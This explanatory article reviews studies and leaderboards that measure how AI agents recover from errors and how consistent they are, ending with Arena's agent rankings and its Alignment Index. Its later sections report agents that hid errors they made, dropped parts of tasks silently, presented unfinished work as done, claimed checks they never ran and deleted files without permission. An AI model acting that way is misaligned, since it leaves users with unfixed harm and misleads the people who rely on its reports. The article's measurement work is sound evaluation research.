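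The agents in Duan and colleagues' study fixed 52 per cent of their errors, while those in *SecondChance* fixed 2 per cent without help. Differences in the kinds of error probably explain much of the gap. A click in the wrong box shows on the screen at once, but when an agent in *SecondChance* switched on roaming for the wrong phone line, the system reported success. Dokme and colleagues also kept only errors that still left something to repair, which excluded any that the agent fixed immediately.

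Most models did not mention the error either. Without a repair plan, GPT-6.1-sol told the simulated customer about it in 74 per cent of customer-service runs, and no other model did so in more than 6 per cent. With a plan, some models admitted the error without correcting it. The small model gpt-oss-20b admitted it in 61 per cent of its runs and corrected it in none.

### Repeating the same task

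Evaluators can also run the same task several times to estimate the chance that k runs all succeed, often written pass^k.

Suppose two agents each succeed in 75 per cent of runs, and each task is run eight times. The first agent has a 75 per cent chance of success on every task, so it passes all eight runs on 10 per cent of tasks. The second always succeeds on three quarters of the tasks and always fails on the rest, so it passes all eight runs on 75 per cent of tasks. A business can rely on the second agent once it knows which tasks not to give it.

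Repeated runs measure consistency, but an agent can be consistent without ever correcting itself. An agent that makes an error in 4 per cent of runs and never fixes one succeeds 96 per cent of the time, as does an agent that makes an error in 20 per cent of runs and fixes four fifths of those errors. Both pass eight runs in a row about 72 per cent of the time.

### Tasks split across several turns

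Laban, Hayashi and colleagues combined repeated runs with a misleading start in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026, first released in 2025). For each of six tasks, such as writing code, querying a database and solving maths problems, they split each of about 100 instructions into pieces. In one maths problem, the user first asks how much profit a friend made on a house, and only later gives the purchase price, the cost of repairs and the rise in value.

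GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per turn. The model under test could answer at any turn and got credit for its best answer. As a control, the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a list. Models then achieved 95.1 per cent of their score with the original instruction, so the rewording lowered scores only slightly.

Splitting the instruction across turns lowered the scores of 15 models by an average of 39 per cent. GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 93.0 to 46.0 per cent on database queries and from 96.6 to 72.6 per cent on code. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, reliability fell greatly even when the instruction was split into only two pieces.

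Laban and colleagues ran every instruction ten times, which let them divide the loss into two parts. They defined a model's aptitude on an instruction as the 90th percentile of its ten scores, roughly its best performance, and its unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Splitting the instruction reduced aptitude by 16 per cent and increased unreliability by 112 per cent. A model's good and bad runs of the same split instruction differed by 50 points on average.

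This division is crude because four of the six tasks are pass-or-fail. With the usual percentile formula, a model gets the maximum aptitude score on such a task if at least two of its ten runs succeed, and the maximum unreliability score if between two and eight succeed. A drop from ten successes to eight therefore leaves aptitude unchanged but raises unreliability from its minimum to its maximum, and a drop from eight to two changes neither score. The result shows that models could still solve most of the tasks some of the time, but not how often.

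Laban and colleagues concluded that models do not recover from mistakes made earlier in a conversation. Models often answered before they had all the information, guessed the rest and then built on their own wrong answers. In one variant, a final message told the model that its earlier answers were wrong and listed every requirement again. Scores rose but stayed below those for a single complete message, which is fairly direct evidence of poor recovery. Laban and colleagues advise users to start a new conversation.

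*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) objects that the simulated users are passive and don't correct a model's wrong assumptions. It attributes the loss in performance to a gap between how users express themselves and how models interpret them, rather than to unreliable models. A real customer might well say "no, Friday" in the second turn. But results from the variant with a final correction suggest that such corrections would recover only part of the loss, and Laban and colleagues expect real conversations to go worse than their simulations.

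### Newer models

The effect persists in newer models but seems to be shrinking. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found a drop of 33 per cent instead of 39. Some of these models lost only 10 to 20 per cent on Python tasks.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran the same six tasks on five models. When the instruction arrived in pieces, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points out of 100, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, GPT-4o lost 19.3, DeepSeek V3.2 lost 21.1 and the small Qwen3-14B lost 22.4. GPT-4o lost about 28 points in the original study, so the two sets of numbers are not directly comparable.

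Search tools do not remove the problem. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a drop with every document-search method it tried, and the best method had the largest drop.

An agent that gives the best single replies may not hold the best conversations. Grok had the highest score on complete instructions but not the smallest loss. In *SCB* (2026), a test of voice systems, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview Native Audio Dialog led the commercial systems with 85.0 per cent on complete instructions, but fell to 55.0 per cent when the instructions came in pieces. GPT-4o Realtime rose from 70.0 to 76.6 per cent and took the lead. That was still below the 81.6 per cent it scored when all the pieces came in one message.

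Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's own earlier replies cause it to fail. They took failed conversations, replaced one of the model's replies with "Acknowledged", and replayed the user's later messages. In 76 of 157 conversations with a pass-or-fail result, at least one such edit turned the failure into a success.

The 48 per cent figure overestimates the harm, because each conversation had about six chances to succeed and the models' answers varied between reruns. In a stricter comparison with plain reruns of Qwen3-14B, 57 of 219 edits improved the result, 35 made it worse and 127 changed nothing. A model's earlier replies can therefore damage its later ones, but deleting them all does not solve the problem. Replacing every earlier reply rescued 51 per cent of failed conversations but spoiled 15 per cent of successful ones.

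Training may help more. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained models to wait for all the information before answering, and then to answer as they would have answered a single complete message. It concludes that training can largely close the performance gap between instructions that arrive in pieces and instructions given all at once.

### The first wrong step

Tracing a failed run back to its first error shows whether the agent could still have recovered. Wang and colleagues found that errors typically occur early and become visible much later. In *Lost in Recovery* (2026), a language model marked the step at which failed computer-use runs first went wrong, and the agent then resumed from various points. With the same number of attempts, resuming partway through worked better than starting over. But the test setup located the error and returned the agent to an earlier point, and a deployed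 agent would have to do both itself.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, measured how often a failed run contains a fatal error. For each change an agent made to the database in 596 failed τ-bench runs, they checked whether the correct actions could still reach the right final state afterwards. Only 66 of the runs (11.1 per cent) contained a change that made this impossible. The share was about 2 per cent in the retail tasks and nearly 40 per cent in the airline tasks.

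In the other runs, the agent stopped or passed the customer to a human when it could still have achieved the goal. The agents were weak, succeeding in 64 of 660 runs, so stronger ones may fail in other ways.

The study also casts doubt on tools that automatically locate the decisive error. A rule that always named the last step matched the labelled error 67 to 96 per cent of the time, because the labelled error was usually the step where the agent gave up. When replay could confirm which step was fatal, the rule did little better than chance. A tracing tool's accuracy therefore means little unless it is compared with the rule's.

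### Scores that reward streaks

Ji, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *ClawArena*, built consistency into the score itself. Their test has 12 workplace scenarios with 337 rounds of questions. The evidence conflicts and changes along the way. In one case, a message puts an outage at four minutes and a monitoring log puts it at 47. Each model gets a Composite Reliability Score:

`score = (completion + cohesion × dispersion)/2`

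Completion is the share of rounds the agent passed. Ji and colleagues define cohesion and dispersion by counting unbroken runs of passes and failures, but both can be calculated more simply from neighbouring pairs of rounds. Cohesion is the share of these pairs in which the agent passed both rounds, and dispersion is 1 minus the share in which it failed both.

| Results over five rounds | Completion | Cohesion | Dispersion | Score |
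|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, fail, pass, fail, pass | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Pass, pass, pass, fail, fail | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| Fail, fail, pass, pass, pass | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| Pass, pass, fail, pass, pass | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Pass, pass, pass, pass, fail | 0.8 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.78 |

The score does not reward recovery. The agent that fails twice and recovers each time gets 0.30, while the one that fails in round four and never succeeds again gets 0.49. An agent that starts badly and recovers scores the same as one that starts well and then fails. A pass after a failure also doesn't prove that the agent repaired anything, because the next round may test something else.

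In practice, the streak terms add little information beyond the completion rate. If an agent passes each round independently with probability p, its expected cohesion is p² and its expected dispersion is 1 − (1 − p)². GPT-5.5 passed 78.3 per cent of rounds, so its expected cohesion is 61.4 per cent and its expected dispersion is 95.3 per cent. Its actual values were 61.2 and 95.1 per cent. The predictions for GLM-5.1 are also within a percentage point of its actual values. These models' passes and failures are about as clustered as they would be by chance.

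### The case for recovery

The main argument for ranking agents on whole dialogues is that customers want their goal met. In Siro and colleagues' film study, for instance, raters forgave a poor suggestion if a good one followed.

A second argument for testing recovery is safety. Suppose one agent makes an error in 10 per cent of dialogues but catches and fixes nine in ten of them, leaving 1 per cent of customers with a problem. An agent that errs in only 2 per cent of dialogues but never notices leaves twice as many, and nobody knows which customers to call. The first agent is probably also the better choice when an unexpected event, such as a change of rules, makes errors more common for both.

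This argument holds only for agents that catch their errors. The results in *SecondChance* suggest that few models do so when the error is silent, so an evaluator should measure this ability before giving an agent credit for it.

### The case for consistency

A customer may act on an error before the agent corrects it, as the restaurant customer could have done by ending the chat early. Corrections also take time. In the customer-service part of *SecondChance*, GPT-6.1-sol's full recoveries took a median of 11 agent calls without a plan and 15 with a plan that told it to explain the error and ask before fixing it. Corrections may also reduce customers' trust, but the study could not measure this because its customers were simulated.

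Attempts to recover from an error can do further damage, and successful corrections don't always last. A payment may go through even if the request times out, and Woo and colleagues warn that retrying without checking can make the payment twice. In the tool-calling tasks, 13 of the 84 runs that corrected the error with the help of a plan later undid the correction.

A score based on the outcome can miss errors that the agent never corrected. In *SecondChance*'s app tasks, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the official test still contained the original error, and in some of them a duplicate payment remained. A judge who reads the whole dialogue may still miss such an error, because the agent may never mention it, so the judge also needs to see the account records.

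### When a corrected mistake should count

Both sides can be right, depending on how much harm a corrected mistake does compared with an uncorrected one. Take two agents with the same rates as in the error-and-repair model, but with at most one error per dialogue. Agent A errs in 15 per cent of dialogues and corrects 90 per cent of its errors. Agent B errs in 5 per cent and corrects 10 per cent. If an uncorrected error costs 1 and a corrected one costs c, the average cost per dialogue is

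`A: 0.135c + 0.015`
`B: 0.005c + 0.045`

Agent A is better if c is below about 0.23, meaning that correcting a mistake prevents more than about three quarters of the harm. This depends on whether the error is reversible, whether the user can see it, and how much harm it does before it is corrected.

If an agent books a table for Thursday instead of Friday, it can correct the error as long as the restaurant has a table free on Friday, so c is small and A should rank first. Cancelling the wrong ticket on a sold-out flight cannot be undone, even if the agent notices a minute later. Dokme and colleagues traced 30 tool-calling runs step by step. In nine runs, the error immediately made a fix impossible, and for errors like these only the error rate matters. In 14 others, a fix was still possible at the end.

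Who can catch a mistake depends on whether the customer can see it. If the agent writes the wrong day in a confirmation, the customer may object, which gives even an agent that never checks its work a chance to correct it. If the agent switches on roaming for the wrong phone line, the customer won't notice until a bill arrives or a phone stops working abroad. An agent that finds such an error unprompted and reports it deserves more credit than one that corrects a date after a complaint.

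The harm an error causes can matter more than whether it was visible or whether the agent noticed it. Suppose an agent tells a traveller that the eight o'clock train leaves at nine, and corrects itself at half past eight. The dialogue ends with the right time, but the traveller has already missed the train.

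## Rankings from live use

On a live platform, users bring their own tasks, and their reactions show whether a mistake mattered to them. Arena, the site that made pairwise voting the usual way to rank chatbots, has ranked agents by such reactions since 4 June 2026. For this ranking, called Agent Arena, the site assigns each session to a randomly chosen model instead of running head-to-head matches. It then compares the average outcome of each model's sessions with the average across all models.

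The sessions come from Agent Mode, where an agent uses tools to do a job for a user, such as repairing a program or writing a report. In one week around the launch, Arena counted 160,480 tasks, and sessions averaged about 16.5 tool calls. Voting would work poorly for these tasks because a user would have to wait for two agents and check both results before choosing.

### Random assignment instead of a vote

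In a head-to-head vote, both models answer the same message from the same user, so neither gets an easier task. In Agent Arena, models get different tasks, but random assignment gives each model the same mix of tasks on average. If users picked the model themselves, they might give their hardest tasks to the one they trusted most, and that model would then fail more often and look worse than it is.

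Arena calls its method causal tracing. Each session has an outcome Y on a given signal, for example 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A model's score on that signal is

`score = (weighted mean of Y in the model's sessions) − (weighted mean of Y in all sessions)`

The weight of a session is q/p, where p is the probability with which Arena picked the model for that session, and q is the model's share in a fixed baseline, usually the same for every model.

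If Arena has three models and picks model A more often than the others over 100 sessions, each model's share in the baseline is still one third.

| Model | p | Sessions | Successes | Success rate | Weight | Weighted successes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 50 | 40 | 80% | 0.67 | 26.7 | +20 points |
| B | 0.3 | 30 | 18 | 60% | 1.11 | 20.0 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 20 | 8 | 40% | 1.67 | 13.3 | −20 points |

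After weighting, each model counts for 33.3 sessions. The weighted successes add up to 60 out of 100, so the baseline is 60 per cent and A scores 80 − 60 = 20 points. Half the sessions went to the best model, so without the weights the baseline would be 66 per cent and A would score only 14 points.

The gap between A and B is 20 points with either baseline. The weights affect gaps only when Arena changes the probabilities over time. Suppose A gets half the sessions in a week of easy tasks and a tenth in an equally busy week of hard ones. Most of the sessions in A's plain average would come from the easy week, but weighting easy-week sessions by 0.67 and hard-week sessions by 3.33 makes the two weeks count equally.

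Arena publishes a 95 per cent confidence interval with each estimate. In the example, A's score is uncertain by about 12 points and B's by about 14. Arena also gives recent sessions extra weight, which keeps the ranking current but reduces the amount of data behind each score.

Dropping the vote requires a larger sample, because differences between tasks and users no longer cancel out within each comparison. Detecting a 2-percentage-point difference between two models that succeed about 60 per cent of the time takes roughly 9,400 sessions per model for 80 per cent power. This estimate may be too low, because it assumes independent sessions and one person may start dozens.

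### The five launch signals

At launch, Arena computed a separate ranking for each of five signals and averaged them into a headline score. One of the signals involves Bash, a language for typing commands to a computer.

| Signal | How Arena scored it at launch | What it judges |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on an approve or disapprove button during the task | The end of the task |
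| Praise against complaint | A success if the user's messages contain more explicit praise than complaint | The whole task |
| Steerability | After a correction such as "no, do X instead", whether the user accepts the fix | Recovery after a user's correction |
| Bash recovery | How many further bash commands the agent needs after an error until one works, with a penalty for giving up | Recovery without the user's help |
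| Tool hallucination | A failure if the agent calls a tool that does not exist | Single steps |

Two of the five signals, which made up 40 per cent of the headline score, measured recovery. There were many cases to measure. Arena reported that after the agent's first reply, 50 per cent of users took back some control over the work and 22 per cent handed over more.

The signals can disagree about a single conversation. Suppose the booking agent says Thursday, the customer complains, the agent moves the table to Friday, and she thanks it and clicks approve. The task passes on confirmed success and the correction passes on steerability. But the task does not count as a success on praise, because praise has to outnumber complaints and she gave one of each. An agent that had booked Friday at once would pass on praise if she thanked it, but would earn nothing on steerability because she never corrected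 it.

The launch ranking ran from GPT 5.5 (High), 10.7 per cent above the baseline, to Grok 4.3, 25.1 per cent below it. Arena calls these scores "net improvement". "High" is a setting for how much reasoning the model does. So far Arena has compared only the main model in each agent, though the same method could compare tools or instructions if Arena assigned those at random too.

### From recovery to reliability

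The original steerability score covered only sessions in which a user had corrected the agent. Agents differ in how often they need correcting, so the score was flawed even with random assignment. For example, users might correct agent A in 20 per cent of sessions and agent B in 5 per cent. If A fixes 50 per cent of those mistakes and B fixes 40 per cent, A ranks higher, even though it leaves an unfixed mistake in 10 per cent of all its sessions and B in only 3 per cent.

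On 30 September 2026, Arena changed the score, explaining that a model that got things right the first time had earned no credit. The score now includes every reply that Arena can judge, even those that needed no correction. Repeated corrections still count more heavily than a single one that the agent resolves immediately.

Arena replaced bash recovery on 12 October for a similar reason. The old score excluded sessions without errors and counted any working command after a failure as a recovery, even an unrelated one. Its simple rules for spotting errors also flagged some correct commands and missed some real failures. The new signal, Bash Reliability, uses an LLM judge to decide which commands failed because of the agent, and counts failures per command.

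Replacing commands per recovery with failure rate can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose that in 100 commands agent A fails ten times and succeeds on the next try each time, while agent B fails three times in a row and then succeeds. A ranks higher on the old signal because it needs one further command to recover from a failure, while B needs three. On the new signal B ranks higher, with a failure rate of 3 per cent compared with A's 10 per cent.

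These changes moved the ranking towards agents that make fewer mistakes. A quick correction still lowers steerability less than a series of failed ones, and confirmed success still treats a corrected task like one with no errors, since only the user's last click counts. But no signal now covers only the sessions in which something went wrong. Arena's reasoning is persuasive for an overall ranking, because a separate recovery score gives credit only to agents that had something go wrong. Measuring how well agents recover would still require the old kind of signal, preferably with the same planted error for every agent.

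### An index that looks like Elo

Another weakness of scores relative to an average is that they change whenever the set of models being compared does. If a fourth model with a 90 per cent success rate joins the three in the example, the baseline rises from 60 to 67.5 per cent and A falls from +20 to +12.5, though its own success rate is the same. Claude Opus 5 (High) stood at +12.19 per cent in Arena's ranking of 13 August, and Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) at +20.35 per cent in October. The difference between these scores doesn't measure how much the Claude models improved, because they were compared with different sets of models.

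Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026), which collects Arena's announcements, reports that on 18 November Arena began anchoring its scores to a set of established models, so that a model's score no longer drops just because the average rises. The new Agent Arena Index covers more than 10.9 million sessions. Six narrower indexes cover agentic work, coding, chat, task outcomes, tool use and steering.

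Arena also renamed the confirmed success signal Task Completion, but still measures it the same way. It retired the tool hallucination signal because leading models now rarely call tools that don't exist, so the signal can't separate them. Four of the launch signals remain, two of them redefined. If Arena still averages them equally, each now makes up a quarter of the average, up from a fifth.

Index scores for the leading agents lie between about 1,200 and 1,500, a range that resembles Elo ratings. The Elo formula does not apply to them because the agents have played no matches, so a 107-point lead on the index does not imply the 65 per cent chance of winning that it would on the Elo scale.

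### Two leaders on the same day

On 22 November 2026, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) ranked 69 models on 1,064,228 sessions. The index and Task Completion alone had different leaders.

| Agent | Coding Index | Task Completion on coding | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1st, 1,487 | 2nd, 1,338 | $33.11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | 2nd, 1,380 | 3rd, 1,334 | $8.60 |
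| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Max) | 3rd, 1,329 | 1st, 1,346 | $8.38 |
| GPT-6 Astra (Max) | 8th, 1,279 | 5th, 1,298 | $13.43 |

Sonnet's 8-point lead on Task Completion is too small to rule out chance. The *Coding Index* lists scores without confidence intervals, but the margin of error can be roughly estimated. If the sessions were spread evenly, each model would have about 15,400. If every session also ended in a verdict and the scale worked like Elo's, the margin on the gap between two models would be about 8 points. The true margin is probably much wider, because many users never click a button to give a verdict, and Fable joined the agent ranking on 11 November, nearly six weeks after Sonnet.

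Fable's 107-point lead on the index is much larger. If the index is a plain average of its four signals, Fable averages about 1,537 on the other three (praise against complaint, steerability and Bash Reliability) and Sonnet about 1,323. An agent can lose points on all three for mistakes along the way. So the two agents seem to satisfy users about equally often in the end, but Fable seems to do so with fewer complaints, corrections or failed commands.

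A buyer who cares only about finished tasks has little reason to pay four times as much for Fable, but a buyer whose staff would have to supervise the agent might. Recovery also adds to the bill. Arena found that some models with low list prices are expensive in practice because they take more steps or need more turns to satisfy the user.

The choice of weights does not determine which model leads here. On the same assumption, Sonnet would come first only if Task Completion made up more than about 96 per cent of the index. The same eight models also hold the first eight places on both measures.

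### The order from votes

The text leaderboard, which Arena still builds from pairwise votes on everyday chat, gives different results. On 18 November it covered 422 models and 9,191,536 votes. Fable 5.2 was not on it yet, but according to Arena's figures, three of its top eight models also appear on the coding lists with the same settings.

| Model | Text votes | Coding Index | Task Completion on coding |
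|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1st, 1,526 | 7th, 1,291 | 6th, 1,293 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 5th, 1,507 | 5th, 1,315 | 8th, 1,276 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 8th, 1,502 | 10th, 1,263 | 11th, 1,243 |

Gemini's 19-point lead over Opus on votes is unlikely to be due to chance. In a mid-November version of the text leaderboard, Arena put Gemini's margin of error at ±10 points and Opus's at ±6, so the gap is uncertain by about 12 points. Gemini also led by 17 points on Task Completion but trailed by 24 on the Coding Index.

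The largest difference is for OpenAI, which had no models in the top 15 on the text leaderboard but six in the top 15 on the Coding Index.

Differences in the tasks could explain much of this. A model can be pleasant to chat with and mediocre at repairing software, and a ranking by votes on coding sessions might agree with the Coding Index. Most text votes are also judgements of a single reply, if the earlier counts of conversation length still hold. Separating the effect of the method from that of the tasks would require votes and signals on the same sessions.

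### Mistakes that users miss

None of the signals in the main index is good at catching errors that the user doesn't notice. If an agent says it has checked a file when it hasn't, the user may well click approve. In one sample of requests with several parts, Arena found that agents covered every part 58 per cent of the time, left one incomplete 34 per cent, and dropped one without saying so 8 per cent.

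Arena introduced the Alignment Index on 8 October 2026 to measure failures of this kind. According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), it has three signals:

- **Unauthorised action** means doing something the user did not allow.
- **False attribution** means crediting the user with a choice or approval they did not give.
- **Deceptive completion** means presenting unfinished work as finished.

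The first edition compared 27 models over 90,000 sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers. Arena also reported agents that deleted files without permission and agents that claimed to have done checks they never ran.

Arena revised the method on 17 November, according to Releasebot. The first version relied partly on users pushing back, which misses problems that users don't notice. LLM judges now read each sampled session in full, including the tool calls and their results. The judges come from several companies, and Arena flags a session only when a majority agree.

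The revised rules are strict. If a user asks whether a newsletter is scheduled yet, and the agent schedules it and then says it is scheduled, the session counts as an unauthorised action, because the user did not ask for it to be scheduled. If a user asks the agent to turn all of their notes into slides, and the slides cover only seven of the eight points, the session counts as a deceptive completion even if the agent never says the work is done.

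Measured failure rates generally rose after the revision, but the order of the models stayed broadly the same. Majority voting reduces the effect of careless errors by individual judges. If three judges each err independently in 10 per cent of sessions, the majority would be wrong in only 2.8 per cent. Voting does not correct an error that all the judges share, such as reading a rule too strictly.

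Arena keeps the Alignment Index separate from its main ranking, the Agent Arena Index. An agent that hides unfinished work can therefore still do well on the main ranking, so anyone choosing an agent needs to look at both.

### Votes cast by a trained model

Arena has also found a way to produce pairwise rankings before people have voted. AutoEval, introduced on 30 July 2026, uses a reward model, which is a model trained to predict human preferences, in this case from millions of Arena votes. It gives each reply a single number, and Arena turns those numbers into a ranking in four steps:

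1. Take real prompts and replies from the live site.
2. Have the new model answer the same prompts.
3. Score both replies and convert the difference into a fraction of a win.
4. Combine these fractions with the human votes on other models and compute ratings in the usual way.

If the new model's reply scores 2.0 and the other reply 1.2, the new model gets 1/(1 + e^(−0.8)), or 0.69 of a win. Kargi and Salinas applied the same kind of formula to LLM judges. Results appear in under an hour, and Arena labels them AutoEval scores until enough people have voted.

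As a test, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to rate models released later. Its ratings had a rank correlation above 0.98 with the scores from live votes. In head-to-head comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better one over 90 per cent of the time when the true gap exceeded 10 points, and every time when it exceeded 15. Arena also reports that the text version of AutoEval predicts human votes 8 to 10 per cent more accurately than LLM judges such as GPT-5.

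That is accurate enough to find the strong models in a large group. It is less useful at the top of the text leaderboard, where the first 15 models are within 35 points of one another and neighbours are often less than 5 points apart. The live votes can't separate models that close either.

AutoEval covers text, images and code, but it would be a poor measure of how well a model recovers from its own earlier mistakes, because the new model answers prompts that people wrote during conversations with other models. Arena lists multi-turn votes among the difficulties, because a vote at the end of a conversation may reflect something that happened much earlier.

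### What live signals cannot settle

The ranking reflects how well agents do on the tasks that Arena's users choose. At launch, code writing was the largest category, at 17.5 per cent of tasks, followed by research at 10.8 per cent and planning at 10.6 per cent. Random assignment makes the comparison fair for that mix, but a company that needs an agent to change flight bookings would learn little from the ranking. The narrower indexes help when one of them covers tasks similar to the company's own.

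Several signals also depend on what users write and how a program interprets it. Polite users complain less, and some unhappy users leave. If a weak agent causes more unhappy users to leave before they click anything, its Task Completion score will be too high, because the sessions that still produce a verdict are no longer a random sample.

Steerability may reward agents for giving in, because an agent passes if it pleases the user by carrying out a mistaken correction and may fail if it rightly objects. When users corrected them, agents sounded firm in 26 per cent of cases, declined to make the change in 2.7 per cent and argued that the user was wrong in 1.4 per cent, though some users must be mistaken more often than that.

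Equal weighting is also a choice, and the signals overlap. A message such as "this is broken, do it again" can count against an agent as both a complaint and a correction, so one mistake may lower two of the four scores. Weights matter most for closely ranked models. If the index is a plain average, Gemini 4 Carbon would overtake Claude Opus 5.5 (High) on coding once Task Completion made up more than about 69 per cent of it. Arena publishes the separate signals, so readers can apply their own weights.

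### Doing business with the companies it ranks

Arena announced in October 2026 that it had raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion. According to TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*, its backers include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and its founders answer concerns about this by stressing the "structural neutrality" of their method. Arena also tests unreleased models privately for their makers, a practice Singh and colleagues criticised, and shares the conversations with the makers to help improve the models. It advertises one of its own products, a router called Max that picks a model for each request, by citing Max's results in Agent Arena.

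In *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, the investment researchers at Sacra see the appearance of a conflict of interest even if the scoring is sound. They also note that Arena's business depends on its reputation for neutrality, since AI companies want an evaluation that others believe. That gives Arena a reason to be careful, but it can't replace outside checks.

Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, contains its main replies and requires at least one model in every battle to be publicly available. Public models usually have equal chances of being sampled. When the chances differ, Arena reweights the data to keep the scores unbiased, but this does not narrow the confidence intervals of the models it samples less.

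The policy also points to the ranking code and the part of the data that Arena publishes, so outsiders can recompute the ratings from votes. Agent Arena is harder to audit. Arena has promised to publish scores recalculated under the new definitions of steerability and Bash Reliability, and anyone could use those scores to check the averaging. But checking whether a message was a complaint, or whether the agent caused a command to fail, would require the sessions, which often contain users' private files and code.
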